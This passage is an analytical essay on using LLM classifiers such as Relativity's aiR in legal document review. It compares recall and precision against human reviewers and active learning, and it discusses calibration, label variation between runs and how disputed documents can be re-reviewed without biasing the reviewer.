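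The intervals are wide because the recall figures rest on only 73 responsive documents, but the gap in recall is still too large to put down to chance. The reviewers' process found 47 of the 73, and aiR found 64, or 17 more. aiR selected about 224 of the sample's 1,000 documents, while the reviewers accepted about 120, so each additional responsive document came with about five additional non-responsive ones. Across the whole collection, a party relying on aiR would have produced roughly 10,000 documents instead of 5,400.

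In the commentary *Gen AI TAR*, legal technology analyst Cameron calls the study serious work and notes that Redgrave counted close calls against the AI. Cameron also points out that the results depend on one expert, who changed 10 of his own decisions after reading aiR's reasons. He adds that the human team's standard check of its null set had reported 100% recall. Cimplifi calls the exercise a baseline and says that its real engagements add quality control and expert oversight, so a better-supervised team might have missed fewer documents.

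The comparison of hours also needs care, because the 18 hours produced labels that nobody had confirmed. Keeling writes that aiR, which selects more broadly, would send more documents to people for possible review. At the industry rate of 50 to 60 documents an hour, reading 10,000 selected documents would take another 170 to 200 hours. The total would still be far less than 1,123 hours, but the review would become a filtered one, and its recall would then depend on the people doing the reading.

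### The same data, compared like for like

Cormack and Grossman's October 2026 reanalysis focused on that dependence. In the published comparison, contract lawyers had confirmed every document credited to active learning and none of those credited to aiR, so the headline figures compared a filtered review with an unfiltered one. Because the reviewers had eventually coded all 45,004 documents, Cormack and Grossman could calculate the results the study had left out.

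| Recall against the expert | Filtered by the contract lawyers | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity's active learning | 64% | 97.2% |
| Relativity's aiR | 59.5% | 88% |

Redgrave had compared the top-left figure with the bottom-right one. Within either column, active learning does better. The filter lowers the recall of both tools by about 30 points because the contract lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive. No classifier whose selections they had to approve could have reached much more than 65% recall.

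The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks because it counts every document the active-learning tool had put in front of reviewers, which was 34,409 of 45,004, or 76% of the collection. If richness was 7.3%, as in the sample, only about 9% of those documents were responsive, compared with 28.6% of aiR's selections, and nobody would propose producing them all unread. Cormack and Grossman accept that using active learning without a filter would probably be disproportionate, though they attribute this to the cost of the review.

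Cormack and Grossman's stronger evidence comes from an older kind of classifier that can run without a filter. Scalable continuous active learning, or S-CAL, learns from a fixed number of codings, so people don't have to read every promising document. Cormack and Grossman trained it on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, none of them from the expert's sample, and repeated the trial 20 times. S-CAL estimates its own recall and precision at every possible cutoff, so a team can choose the balance it wants. In their judgement, it substantially matched aiR at both cutoffs that aiR's categories allow. A contract lawyer could code 2,000 documents in about 40 hours. Converting the documents into numerical form took the software under an hour, and training and running S-CAL then took eight seconds.

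On overlap with the expert, however, the best result belonged to aiR.

| Compared with the expert | Overlap |
|---|---|
| aiR, counting only "responsive" and "highly responsive" | 0.421 |
| S-CAL, where it estimated that its recall equalled its precision | 0.361 |
| Contract lawyers | 0.322 |
| aiR, also counting "marginal" and "error" | 0.275 |

An assessor with about 59% recall and 59% precision would have an overlap of 0.421, and one with about 53% for each would have an overlap of 0.361. Cormack and Grossman say the remaining differences are within the sampling error, which is plausible with only 73 responsive documents, but a sample that small could also hide a real advantage for the language model. S-CAL agreed with the expert slightly more often than the contract lawyers did, even though they had trained it. The expert rejected 61% of what those lawyers accepted, so they had not simply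 applied a stricter version of the expert's standard.

Redgrave's practical finding still holds after the reanalysis. A party choosing between those two workflows, run by those people, would have produced more of what the expert considered responsive by using aiR. But the reanalysis shows that most of the gap arose because contract lawyers could veto the older classifier's selections and not aiR's. Removing that veto would have produced much the same gain with the older classifier, which is cheap.

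Redgrave also disagrees with Cormack and Grossman about precision. It had designed the study for a collection in which 20–25% of the documents were responsive, but only 7.3% were, and it suggested that both methods would have been more precise in a richer collection. Cormack and Grossman reply that they know of no evidence for this, and that teams at TREC 2009 reached 67% to 88% precision on requests where at most 1.5% of the emails were responsive.

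Arithmetic supports Redgrave's suggestion if error rates stay the same. In the sample, aiR wrongly accepted about 17% of the non-responsive documents. At 20% richness, the same error rate would give a precision of about 56%. The same arithmetic supports the warning that Cormack and Grossman draw from it. At 1% richness, precision would fall to about 5%, so about 95% of an unfiltered production would be non-responsive. The TREC results show that a classifier can avoid this, but only if it wrongly accepts very few of the non-responsive documents.

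Cormack and Grossman list several limits. The data cover one matter, one team of reviewers and one attempt at writing prompts. The 45,004 documents are a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million. Opioid litigation has had heavy press coverage, so results from it may not carry over to disputes that have had none. Redgrave has kept its prompts and the method for developing them confidential. Relativity declined to say how much use of aiR a subscription covers or what the overage costs, so nobody can compare the running costs.

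### A second study, with a different answer on precision

Keeling and three Redgrave colleagues tested aiR on another matter in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Journal of Technology Law & Policy, *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference*, 2026). The team drew 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files from a matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena and its lawyers had coded the documents. It refined its prompt on two batches of 50 documents, then ran the tool on the full sample. The two lawyers who had led the original review split the sample between them and recoded every document, under instructions not to defer to the tool or the earlier coding. They found 559 documents responsive.

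The tool's answers fell into five groups:

| aiR's label | Documents | Responsive according to the two lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |

Producing only the first group gives 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. Adding the borderline group raises recall to 96.2% but lowers precision to 58.4%. The tool used a language model from May 2024, so current models may well do better.

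Much of the high precision comes from the sample, which the team stratified by custodian and document type and in which 35% of documents were responsive. At the opioid archive's 7.3% richness, the same error rates would give a precision of about 45%. The two lawyers who set the standard had also settled the conflicts used to revise the prompt, so the prompt had already moved towards their reading of the subpoena. This is a milder form of the problem that Cormack and Grossman raise about shared readings of the request in the opioid study.

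In the study, the two lawyers judged who was right when people and the tool disagreed. They sided with the tool in five of six disagreements in the first batch of 50 documents, and in four of ten in the second batch. The team then asked the tool to sort the 1,600 documents by legal issue, and it disagreed with the original reviewers on 380 of them. The lawyers sided entirely with the tool on 44% of those, entirely with the reviewers on 33%, and partly with each on the rest.

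Some of the tool's mistakes were predictable because it read only the extracted text of one document at a time, without dates, file paths or attachments. On an issue limited to 2023, it found every relevant document but had a precision of only 18%, because it could not tell the years apart. It did poorly on spreadsheets and could not detect whether someone had ticked a box on a checklist. On the company's workpapers, which depended on cover pages and linked files, it performed so badly that the team stopped the test.

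### Who benefits from each answer

None of the main participants is neutral. Redgrave advises clients on e-discovery and uses generative AI tools in live matters. Keeling's summary of the opioid study appeared on Relativity's own blog, and Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* offers the full paper for download, calls it independent and promises a 98% cut in review hours. Relativity sells both of the tools that Redgrave compared, so it could gain if customers move to the newer one. Cimplifi markets AI-assisted review and told readers they could adopt the technology confidently, though it calls itself a neutral participant.

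Cormack and Grossman have interests on the other side. They own the trademark on continuous active learning and devised S-CAL, and Grossman runs an e-discovery law and consulting firm. They ran their classifiers on the data after the expert's answers existed, so they could have made choices that favoured their methods, even unintentionally. But they built those classifiers from open-source software that was the baseline at TREC in 2015 and 2016, so others can check the approach. Redgrave deserves credit for giving its data to two likely critics, but while its prompts stay confidential, outsiders cannot repeat the aiR half of the experiment.

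A fixed interest does not neatly explain Keeling's conclusions. In 2020 Keeling and colleagues defended human review because it added precision, and in 2026 Keeling defended aiR because it added recall. Both experiments are consistent with a human filter raising precision but lowering recall, with the amount of recall lost depending on the reviewers.

### Choosing an arrangement

That tradeoff can be measured by the number of non-responsive documents the filter removes for each responsive one it loses. In the 2020 experiment, reviewers removed 161 non-responsive documents from the sample and lost 57 responsive ones, or about three to one. In the opioid study, active learning selected about 765 of every 1,000 documents. Judged by the expert's coding, the contract lawyers removed about 620 non-responsive documents and lost about 24 responsive ones, or roughly 26 to one. Their ratio was higher,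 even though they were much less accurate than the 2020 reviewers, because the classifier had selected far more non-responsive documents for them to remove.

A filter is therefore more useful the more often the classifier's selections are wrong. A team can measure its own rate before committing to a filter by having an expert recode a sample of the documents that the classifier selected and reviewers rejected. If the filter removes three stray documents for each responsive one it withholds, a party that would rather send out the three than withhold the one has no reason to pay for it. If the filter removes 26 for each responsive one, almost any party would want it.

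The contents of the documents can change that calculation. Producing documents unread can expose trade secrets and personal information. Keeling and colleagues warned in 2020 that it may also expose evidence of an unrelated liability, and that the federal rule protecting parties from accidental waiver of privilege is less helpful in government investigations. These risks favour a filter, at least for custodians and folders likely to hold such material. A filter also makes sense where the classifier cannot use the information needed to decide, as with spreadsheets, scanned forms and requests limited by date.

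An unfiltered review suits large collections of ordinary text, short deadlines, classifiers that have done well on a random sample, and cases where missing relevant documents would be worse than including irrelevant ones. It is also more attractive when the available reviewers are hurried or new to the subject.

Letting the machine decide is usually cheaper too. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) collected 47 responses from people in the industry. Of the 23 that priced both services per document, 18 put generative AI review in a lower price band than on-site attorney review, and none put it in a clearly higher one. The figures are self-reported and leave out the cost of human checks, and Robinson is marketing chief at a company that sells generative AI review. A filtered review involves paying for both the software and the lawyers, although the lawyers read only what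 the software selects.

Privilege is a separate decision, and lawyers have been slower to give up the final say on it. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) treats human checking of an AI tool's privilege labels as part of the supervising attorney's professional responsibility. Even with such checking, the tool can produce savings. Mondaq's *Generative AI For Privilege Review* puts the savings at about 75% in one antitrust case, compared with having contract attorneys read document by document, even though the tool flagged documents so broadly that people had to check many of its labels.

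A team can apply different rules to different documents. In the 1,600-document study, it could have let the tool's clear answers stand and had people read only the 368 borderline documents and the 16 errors, which made up 24% of the sample. If those readers had recognised 85% of the responsive documents they saw and accepted nothing else, recall would have risen from 83.9% to about 96%, with precision still around 86%. If reviewers with the same recognition rate had instead been required to confirm the tool's 554 clear selections, recall would have fallen to about 71%.

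## Choosing which disagreements to re-review, and how far to trust the classifier's score

Some of the conflicting codings will be mistakes worth correcting, whoever has the final say by default. Rereading every disputed document would use up much of the time the classifier saved, so a team needs to find the groups of documents where a second reading changes the most codings.

### Building and sampling the lists

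The comparison needs one final set of scores, because in continuous active learning the scores change whenever the classifier retrains. The team can then work in four steps:

1. List the documents that score high but that a reviewer coded non-responsive. Separately, list those that score low but that a reviewer coded responsive. With a language model, the grades at either end of its scale take the place of high and low scores.
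2. Group near-duplicates and email threads, and list the groups in which reviewers coded similar documents differently.
3. Draw a random sample from each list and have a lawyer who knows the case recode it.
4. Re-review the whole of any list on which that lawyer overturned many codings. On the other lists, correct the sampled documents and leave the rest.

The near-duplicate list does not depend on scores, so it can expose a reviewer's mistake that the classifier also makes, provided someone coded another copy correctly. But not every group of near-duplicates with conflicting codes contains a mistake. A reply containing only "thanks" may be non-responsive even if the message above it is responsive, and identical cover emails can have different attachments.

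Suppose reviewers have coded 1,200 documents non-responsive despite a classifier score above 0.9, and 600 responsive despite a score below 0.1. The lawyer recodes 100 from each group and overturns 35 of the reviewers' decisions in the first and 10 in the second.

| | Above 0.9, coded non-responsive | Below 0.1, coded responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on the list | 1,200 | 600 |
| Overturned in a sample of 100 | 35 | 10 |
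| Estimated wrong codings | 420 | 60 |
| 95% interval | about 310 to 540 | about 30 to 105 |
| Documents read for each correction | about 3 | 10 |

At 50 to 60 documents an hour, reading the other 1,100 high-scoring documents would take about 20 hours and recover roughly 385 that the opponent was entitled to. Reading the other 500 low-scoring documents would take about nine hours and keep about 50 irrelevant ones out of the production. Most teams would do the first review and skip the second, unless the irrelevant documents were likely to be sensitive.

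The sample may also show where on a list the mistakes lie. Say one reviewer coded 240 of the 1,200 high-scoring documents, and the lawyer overturned 16 of that reviewer's 20 documents in the sample but only 19 of the other 80. Re-reading all 240 would correct about 190 mistakes, with little more than one document read per correction, compared with about four for the remaining 960. Twenty documents are too few to judge a reviewer by, so the team should sample more of that reviewer's work first. Ahmadia and colleagues report that ordinary quality control rechecks 5% to 15% of each reviewer's documents. They suggest retraining reviewers whose codings a senior lawyer overturns unusually often, and taking them off the review if that fails.

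A team should sample conflicts in both directions. In the opioid study, Redgrave's expert rechecked only documents he had coded non-responsive, and Cameron points out that nobody tested his responsive codings in the same way. Rechecking only non-responsive codings can raise the number of responsive documents but cannot lower it.

Yu and Menzies, in *FAST²* (2017), tested targeted rechecking in simulations of four literature reviews, where people search for relevant papers much as lawyers search for responsive documents. The simulated reviewer had 70% recall and 70% precision. After every 50 papers, the reviewer rechecked the codings that conflicted most with the classifier's predictions, concentrating on papers coded non-relevant. Median recall was 66–70% without rechecking and 81–90% with it. Rechecking increased the amount of reading by 12–54% in three reviews and reduced it by 39% in the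 other.

The simulation makes rechecking look more effective than it is likely to be in practice, because it gave each second look an independent 70% chance of recognising a relevant paper. A real reviewer who misunderstood the protocol would probably repeat the mistake, which is a good reason to have someone else do the recheck.

### Conflicts in a live lawsuit

Real lists can be far more lopsided than those in the example. In *Beyond the Bar* (2024), Omrani, Yang and colleagues ran the first study of a language model prompted with a review protocol in a live case. They prompted GPT-4 with the protocol's description of responsiveness and ran it on samples from 133,638 documents, most of which contract lawyers had already coded. The model graded each document from 1 (not responsive) to 4 (very responsive), and the study counted grades of 2 ("borderline") and above as responsive. Senior lawyers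 on the case then ruled on 547 documents. Against those rulings, GPT-4 had 96% recall and 60% precision, while the contract lawyers had 55% recall and 91% precision. A newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, had 89% recall and 61% precision.

The rulings also show who was right when the contract lawyers and GPT-4 disagreed. The last column below scales the sample results up to the full set of documents that the contract lawyers had coded.

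| Contract lawyers | GPT-4 | Documents ruled on | Ruled responsive | Estimated number in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | Responsive | 162 | 141 | 30,500 |
| Responsive | Non-responsive | 122 | 62 | 1,600 |
| Non-responsive | Responsive | 90 | 38 | 54,900 |
| Non-responsive | Non-responsive | 90 | 3 | 31,600 |

The senior lawyers sided with the contract lawyers on 114 of the 212 disagreements and with GPT-4 on 98. GPT-4 had accepted some 55,000 documents that the contract lawyers had rejected, about 35 times as many as the roughly 1,600 that it had rejected and they had accepted. The senior lawyers' rulings imply that about 23,000 of the 55,000 were responsive, give or take 6,000. Re-reading all 55,000 would have taken roughly 1,000 hours, compared with 30 hours for the 1,600.

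A team with a list of 55,000 documents to re-review would want to split it before reading any of them. The obvious way is by grade, since a "borderline" document is a weaker conflict than a "very responsive" one. Omrani and colleagues merged the grades in their published table, so it does not show how much splitting by grade would have helped.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It used an early 2023 version of GPT-4, and the senior lawyers could see both the contract lawyers' coding and the model's output when they ruled. Most of its authors worked for Relativity, which was developing a product from the prototype, or for the consultancy Redgrave Data. Omrani and colleagues stress that further quality control followed the contract lawyers' coding, so the contract lawyers' 55% recall does not mean the production was inadequate.

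### Sorting conflicts by cause

Overturning a coding corrects one document. Finding out why the conflict arose can correct hundreds, but the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer slip | Overturned codings cluster by reviewer, day or batch, and the lawyer finds them easy to decide | Correct them and re-review that person's or batch's documents |
| Unclear criterion | Several reviewers split over the same topic, and experienced lawyers hesitate too | Have someone with authority over the case decide, then amend the protocol and recode the topic |
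| Context the classifier lacks | Conflicts cluster in spreadsheets, images, attachments or very short emails | Supply the missing text, or send those files to people |
| Badly placed cutoff | Conflicts bunch just to one side of the cutoff, and the lawyer usually agrees with the reviewer | Move the cutoff |
| Faulty prompt | The model gets one topic wrong again and again, often giving the same mistaken reason | Rewrite the prompt, test it on fresh documents and rerun it |

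According to *An Uncommon Task* (2022), a history of legal AI, the senior lawyers who decided appeals in the TREC 2009 exercise were startled by "flagrant errors" in the first reviewers' coding.

Unclear criteria can lead to mistakes by classifiers as well as people. *Automatically Classifying Kano Model Factors in App Reviews* (2023) compared several classifiers on customer reviews that two people had labelled. Every classifier was less accurate on the reviews that the two people had initially labelled differently. For four of the classifiers, the correlation between human disagreement and classifier error was only 0.2 to 0.3, so ambiguity explained a small part of their mistakes. Still, when a classifier and a reviewer disagree about a document that has also divided reviewers, that is a reason to check the protocol before blaming either one.

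Missing context can matter more than the choice of classifier. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict which part of an aircraft display a workshop had replaced. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a classifier given the customer's complaint scored 0.33, and one given the technician's later diagnosis of the same fault scored 0.78. The largest improvement from changing the model was 0.09. In document review, a classifier given an email without its attachment is similarly missing information, and adjusting its cutoff or prompt won't supply it.

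Some tests avoid this problem by removing the difficult files. HaystackID's *Tuning Generative AI-Based Systems to Enhance Document Review* (2025), a review provider's test of aiR, left out spreadsheets, system logs and documents that were very short or very long. This reduced the set from about 30,000 documents to 26,000. In a real matter, someone would still have to review the other 4,000.

HaystackID also tried to fix a prompt. On one of the nine issues in its test, aiR had graded 3,350 documents as borderline. The lawyer who wrote the prompt read the tool's explanations, revised the wording and ran the new version on three samples of 300 documents from that group. Between 49% and 65% of each sample still needed a human decision. HaystackID does not report how many of the rest aiR graded correctly. A prompt that gave doubtful documents confident but wrong labels would also shrink the borderline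 group, and HaystackID warns that such mistakes usually surface only in later sampling.

### When a score is only a ranking

A classifier's score can be read as the probability that a document is responsive only if the classifier is *calibrated*, which means that about 90% of the documents scoring around 0.9 are responsive, about 20% of those scoring around 0.2, and so on. Many classifiers are not calibrated, but their scores may still rank documents very well. Halving every score, for example, would ruin the calibration without changing the order.

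The mismatch has ordinary causes. Some classifiers, including the support vector machine in *FAST²*, measure how far a document lies from a learned boundary between relevant and non-relevant. Software can rescale that distance to a score from 0 to 100 without checking it against outcomes. Training can also distort the scores. Active learning targets relevant documents, so they are much more common in the coded set than in the whole collection, as Yu and Menzies note. A classifier trained on a set that is half responsive will tend to overstate the chance that a document is responsive in a collection where only 2% are.

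To check calibration, a team sorts documents into bands by score, recodes a random sample from each band and compares the share found responsive with the average score. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) computes over ten bands of equal width. Adapted to responsiveness scores, it is:

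expected calibration error = sum over bands of (documents in band / all documents) × |share responsive − average score|

Expected calibration error is an average, so it can hide a large gap in a small group of documents. Suppose 9,500 documents have an average score of 0.02 and 1% of them are responsive, while 500 have an average score of 0.95 and 65% are responsive. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.30, and the expected calibration error is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.025. That looks low, but the classifier is badly overconfident about the documents most likely to be disputed. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap, would be 0.30.

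The overturn rate on a conflict list does not measure a classifier's calibration, because the list contains only documents that a reviewer has already rejected, and each rejection is evidence that the document is not responsive. In the constructed example, the lawyer found only 35% of the rejected documents scoring above 0.9 responsive, which is consistent with a calibrated classifier. Suppose the collection held 12,000 documents in that band, with an average score of 0.92. If the classifier were calibrated, 11,040 of them would be responsive. These could include 420 of the 1,200 documents that reviewers rejected and 10,620 of the 10,800 that they accepted.

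If the scores are poorly calibrated, the team can build its lists from rank instead, which requires no probabilities. Yu and Menzies describe a method that Cormack and Grossman proposed in 2017. Once the review stops, the team finds the point in the ranked queue where the yield of relevant documents fell sharply. It then rechecks documents coded non-relevant before that point and documents coded relevant after it. In the *FAST²* simulations, this method was less dependable than rechecking throughout the review, with median recall ranging from 65% to 87%.

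Asking a language model how confident it is in its labels is not a reliable way to find the doubtful ones. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) had models estimate their confidence in each label. In one run the estimates followed accuracy closely enough to pick out doubtful items, but in another the model was so overconfident that its estimates were useless for this. A team would therefore have to test the confidence figures on its own documents before using them to decide what people should read.

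### What "marginal" means

The labels on a language model's grades don't determine where to set the cutoff. EDRM's *Case Study* (2025), from an e-discovery standards group, describes aiR's scale as one where 2 is borderline and 3 is relevant. eDiscovery Today's *Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI* (2025) refers to a standard cutoff of 3 for the same project. Omrani and colleagues had set their cutoff at 2.

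Cormack and Grossman object that aiR offers only two usable cutoffs, a strict one and a liberal one, and "no principled way to choose between them". That is a fair description of the tool, but a team can choose by sampling documents from each grade. If 20 of 100 sampled borderline documents were responsive, for example, including the whole grade would add about four non-responsive documents for each responsive one. The team can then decide whether that ratio is acceptable. The ratio would apply only to that prompt and collection.

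According to HaystackID, "Error" in aiR marks files that the tool failed to process for technical reasons, so someone has to read them. It does not indicate low responsiveness. The number of borderline and error documents also affects published accuracy figures. HaystackID excluded both groups, together 14% of its main test set, before calculating recall and precision.

### Labels that change between runs

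A language model may label the same document differently on a second run. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, call this variation minor. They say that tools that always choose the model's most likely response label documents more consistently than human review teams do. HaystackID's test supports the claim that the variation is minor, but only for overall results. HaystackID ran the same prompts five times on 500 documents in each of aiR's three modes, and the standard deviation of recall was between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points.

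A model's totals can stay stable between runs while individual labels change. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 records from a literature search twice under nominally identical conditions. Of the 316 eligible records, the first run found 261 and the second found 262, so recall was 83% both times. Yet the runs disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3% of the full set. Fourteen eligible records turned up only in the first run and 15 only in the second.

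Less clear-cut tasks seem to produce more variation. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from court judgments. Two runs matched each other with a score of 78.3%, compared with 88.1% for two human experts. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), a model was given the same prompt five times on the same day to assess whether the tests of a blood glucose meter had used enough meters and measurements. Two runs gave opposite answers after citing different studies within the same document, and the other three answered that they could not determine it.

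A model that answers consistently can also be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, 30 questions about contracts, three times each under four request settings. The answers stayed the same within each setting, but moving from one setting to the next changed 6, 24 and 21 of the 90 answers. The model gave the same answer all twelve times to 20 of the questions, and four of those answers were wrong.

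Only HaystackID's figures come from litigation documents, so the team has to measure how often labels flip in its own review. It can rerun the model on a random sample and count the changes. Rerunning the model on the documents where it disagreed with the reviewer will also show which of its labels flip and are therefore poor evidence against the reviewer. But a rerun limited to those documents can only remove conflicts. It would miss the new conflicts created when labels flip on documents where the reviewer and the model had agreed. The team should also record the model version, prompt and settings, because a change to any of them can alter the labels and make earlier tests out of date.

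The model's stated reason can help identify the cause of a disagreement, for instance by showing that the model keeps treating a supplier as the opposing party. But the reason is also generated text, and Ahmadia and colleagues warn that it may not reflect how the model reached the label. Omrani and colleagues add that it may cite passages that do not exist. Software can check whether a quotation appears in the document, but not whether the quotation decided the outcome. If the model says it rejected an email because of its date, a team can test this by changing the date in a copy and running the model again. A persuasive reason can also sway the lawyer who reads it, so it is safer to look for causes after the sample has been re-coded.

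### Mistakes that appear on no score list

Comparing labels cannot reveal mistakes that the reviewer and the classifier share, as in the invented example of 1,000 documents. A classifier trained on a reviewer's mistakes may learn to repeat them, so that their labels agree but are both wrong.

In *Beyond the Bar*, three of the 90 sampled documents that both GPT-4 and the contract lawyers had rejected were responsive, which scales up to about 1,000 documents. Of the 162 sampled documents that both had accepted, 21 were not responsive, which scales up to about 2,400. Both estimates are rough. They may also be too low, because the senior lawyers who checked the samples could see that the two labels agreed and may have been reluctant to overrule them.

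Adding another run of the same model does not solve this. In the GPT-5.4 test, comparing the two runs would have flagged the 29 eligible records that only one of them found, but not the 40 that both missed. Reviewing disagreements also misses unread documents in the null set. Estimating how many responsive documents all the labels have missed requires a random sample that includes undisputed documents.

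## Re-reviewing disputed documents without steering the reviewer

Once a team has picked the disputed documents to re-review, it has to decide who reads them and what that person sees first, and both choices can change the outcome. A lawyer who knows that the classifier scored a document 95 and that a colleague rejected it starts reading with those two opinions in mind.

### Who decides, and at what cost

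The table estimates the reviewer time needed to settle 1,000 disputed documents in four ways. It assumes a review rate of 60 documents an hour. *A Sprint to the Finish*, a planning guide from the software vendor Everlaw, treats that rate as a reasonable starting point unless the documents are long or complex. The table also assumes that two blind reviewers would disagree on 30% of the documents, as Teams A and B did in the Verizon experiment.

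| Method | Readings | Hours | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reviewer looks again | 1,000 | 17 | The reviewer may repeat a misreading of the protocol or defend the earlier answer |
| A senior lawyer decides | 1,000 | 17, at a higher rate | One person's reading becomes the standard, mistakes included |
| Two reviewers code blind and a third breaks ties | 2,300 | 38 | Mistakes that both reviewers make go unchallenged |
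| A panel of three reads and discusses | 3,000 | 100, with a minute's discussion of each document | Members may follow whoever is senior or speaks first |

Sending documents back to the same reviewer costs little and catches lapses of attention, provided the reviewer cannot see the earlier coding. It does little to correct errors caused by misunderstanding the protocol. A senior lawyer on the case, unlike a contract reviewer, can decide what an ambiguous request means. But senior lawyers aren't always consistent either. Grossman, for example, reversed some of her own rulings.

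Blind coding with a tie-breaker gives the same result as a majority vote of three. Suppose each reviewer codes 80% of the disputed documents correctly and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the documents and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. But disputed documents are harder than average, and if each reviewer codes only 60% correctly, the majority is right on 64.8%. The majority will be wrong on 64.8% if a badly worded protocol misleads each reviewer on 60% of the documents.

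In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had trained law students check debt-collection files against seven legal requirements to build an answer key. Kappa was between 0.50 and 0.77 on the five requirements where readers disagreed, so the team had a third person read each file independently and took the majority answer. Each reading took 14 minutes on average, or about 42 minutes per case, compared with the roughly four minutes the court's own attorneys spend.

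A panel is too expensive for individual documents but useful for questions that affect many of them. For example, a few lawyers could settle in one meeting whether deleting a spare copy counts as destroying evidence, and the answer may determine how a hundred emails are coded. For other documents, a sensible compromise is to have two people code blind and send only the ones they disagree on to the senior lawyer, without revealing how either person coded them.

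### The expert's second look

In the opioid study, as Keeling describes it, the subject-matter expert first coded the sample blind. He then re-read 151 documents that he had coded non-responsive but aiR had labelled responsive, this time with aiR's rationale and citations in front of him. He changed 10 to responsive and, according to Cameron, moved another six to "borderline". In total, he changed his position on 16 of the 151 documents, or 11%.

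Those counts nearly match the rest of the study. The recall and precision that Cormack and Grossman give for aiR, measured against the expert's blind coding, imply the following:

| | aiR: responsive | aiR: non-responsive |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert: responsive** | 64 | 9 |
| **Expert: non-responsive** | 160 | 767 |

By this calculation, there were 160 documents of the kind the expert re-read, not 151. With only 151, aiR's precision would have been 29.8% instead of 28.6%. Neither Keeling nor Cameron explains the other nine. They may have been files that aiR marked "error". The 28.6% figure includes those files, but aiR may not have given any reasons for the expert to read. The gap is too small to affect the arguments about the experiment.

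Keeling interprets the ten changes as responsive documents that the expert had missed and aiR had found. The expert kept his original decision in most cases, so on this view he was using the model as a "second lens on the evidence" rather than deferring to it. Cimplifi, which supplied the contract lawyers, likewise recommends generative AI for second-level review and "expert augmentation".

Cameron objects that no independent expert ruled on the ten changes, so nobody knows whether aiR's reasons were correct or merely convincing. The test also covered only changes from non-responsive to responsive. Cameron argues that the changes are a problem for the study under either interpretation. If they were corrections, the expert's blind coding had missed 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%, so the study had graded a system with 88% recall against coding that was itself about 88% complete. If the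 expert made them only because aiR's reasons were convincing, the study had recorded *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves.

Cameron is right that the experiment cannot show whether the expert was correcting mistakes or deferring to the model. For the same reason, it cannot support Cameron's claim that the study demonstrated automation bias. However, the expert left 135 decisions unchanged, and so was not approving every classification from the model.

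Neither of them discusses a third possibility, that the expert might have changed some answers even without seeing any reasons. Cormack and Grossman list overlaps of 0.602 to 0.806 between two reviews by the same archivist. If the Redgrave expert was about as consistent and marked 73 documents responsive each time, the two sets would share about 65 documents at an overlap of 0.806 and about 55 at 0.602. He would then have marked between 8 and 18 documents responsive that he had rejected the first time, simply because people are inconsistent.

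The comparison is loose because the archivist waited at least two years between reviews and worked on different material, and because the 8 to 18 documents could be anywhere among the 927 that the expert had rejected. But most of them would probably be borderline, and aiR was more likely to have selected borderline documents. A careful person might make about ten changes without help from a model.

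A control group would have helped. Redgrave could have shown the expert aiR's reasons for a random half of the disputed documents and had him re-read the other half without them. One matter may not supply enough documents, though, because a study needs more than 600 in each half to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 7% rate of changed decisions from a 3.5% rate.

### How a one-sided check raises the score

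The published recall of 87.7% (64 of 73 responsive documents) is based on the expert's blind coding, so the ten changes did not inflate it. But if a team adopted the revised coding as its reference, aiR's recall would rise to 89.2% (74 of 83) and its precision would rise from 28.6% to 33.0%, even though aiR had not relabelled anything.

aiR's recall could not have fallen, because the expert re-read only documents that aiR had already selected. Each reversal therefore adds one to both the responsive documents aiR found and the total that exist. If *a* is the number found, *n* the total and *k* the number of reversals, recall goes from *a*/*n* to (*a* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*), which is larger whenever *a* is less than *n* and *k* is above zero. The contract lawyers' recall could rise or fall. They had found 47 of the 73 responsive documents, and after the ten reversals their recall would be between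 56.6% and 68.7%, depending on how many of the ten they had accepted.

Cameron proposes repeating the experiment in both directions, with an independent expert above the original one. Checking both directions would show whether the expert had coded too broadly as well as too narrowly, but the score would still favour the model. The expert disagrees with aiR on every disputed document, so any change he makes brings him into agreement with it. Only changes to documents on which the two already agreed can lower aiR's recall. In the table, the first row uses the experiment's actual result and the other rows use invented numbers of changes.

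| Documents re-read | Number | Decisions changed | aiR's recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rejected, aiR selected | 160 | 10 | 74 of 83, or 89.2% |
| Expert accepted, aiR rejected | 9 | 3 | 64 of 70, or 91.4% |
| Both accepted | 64 | 4 | 60 of 69, or 87.0% |
| Both rejected | 767 | 8 | 64 of 81, or 79.0% |

The documents that both the expert and aiR rejected have the largest effect because there are so many of them. If the expert changed his mind on about one in a hundred of them, aiR's measured recall would drop by almost nine points. Rereading all 767 would take about 13 hours, which is a modest amount of time to spend on a figure that lawyers may have to defend.

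### Evidence that a model's answer sways people

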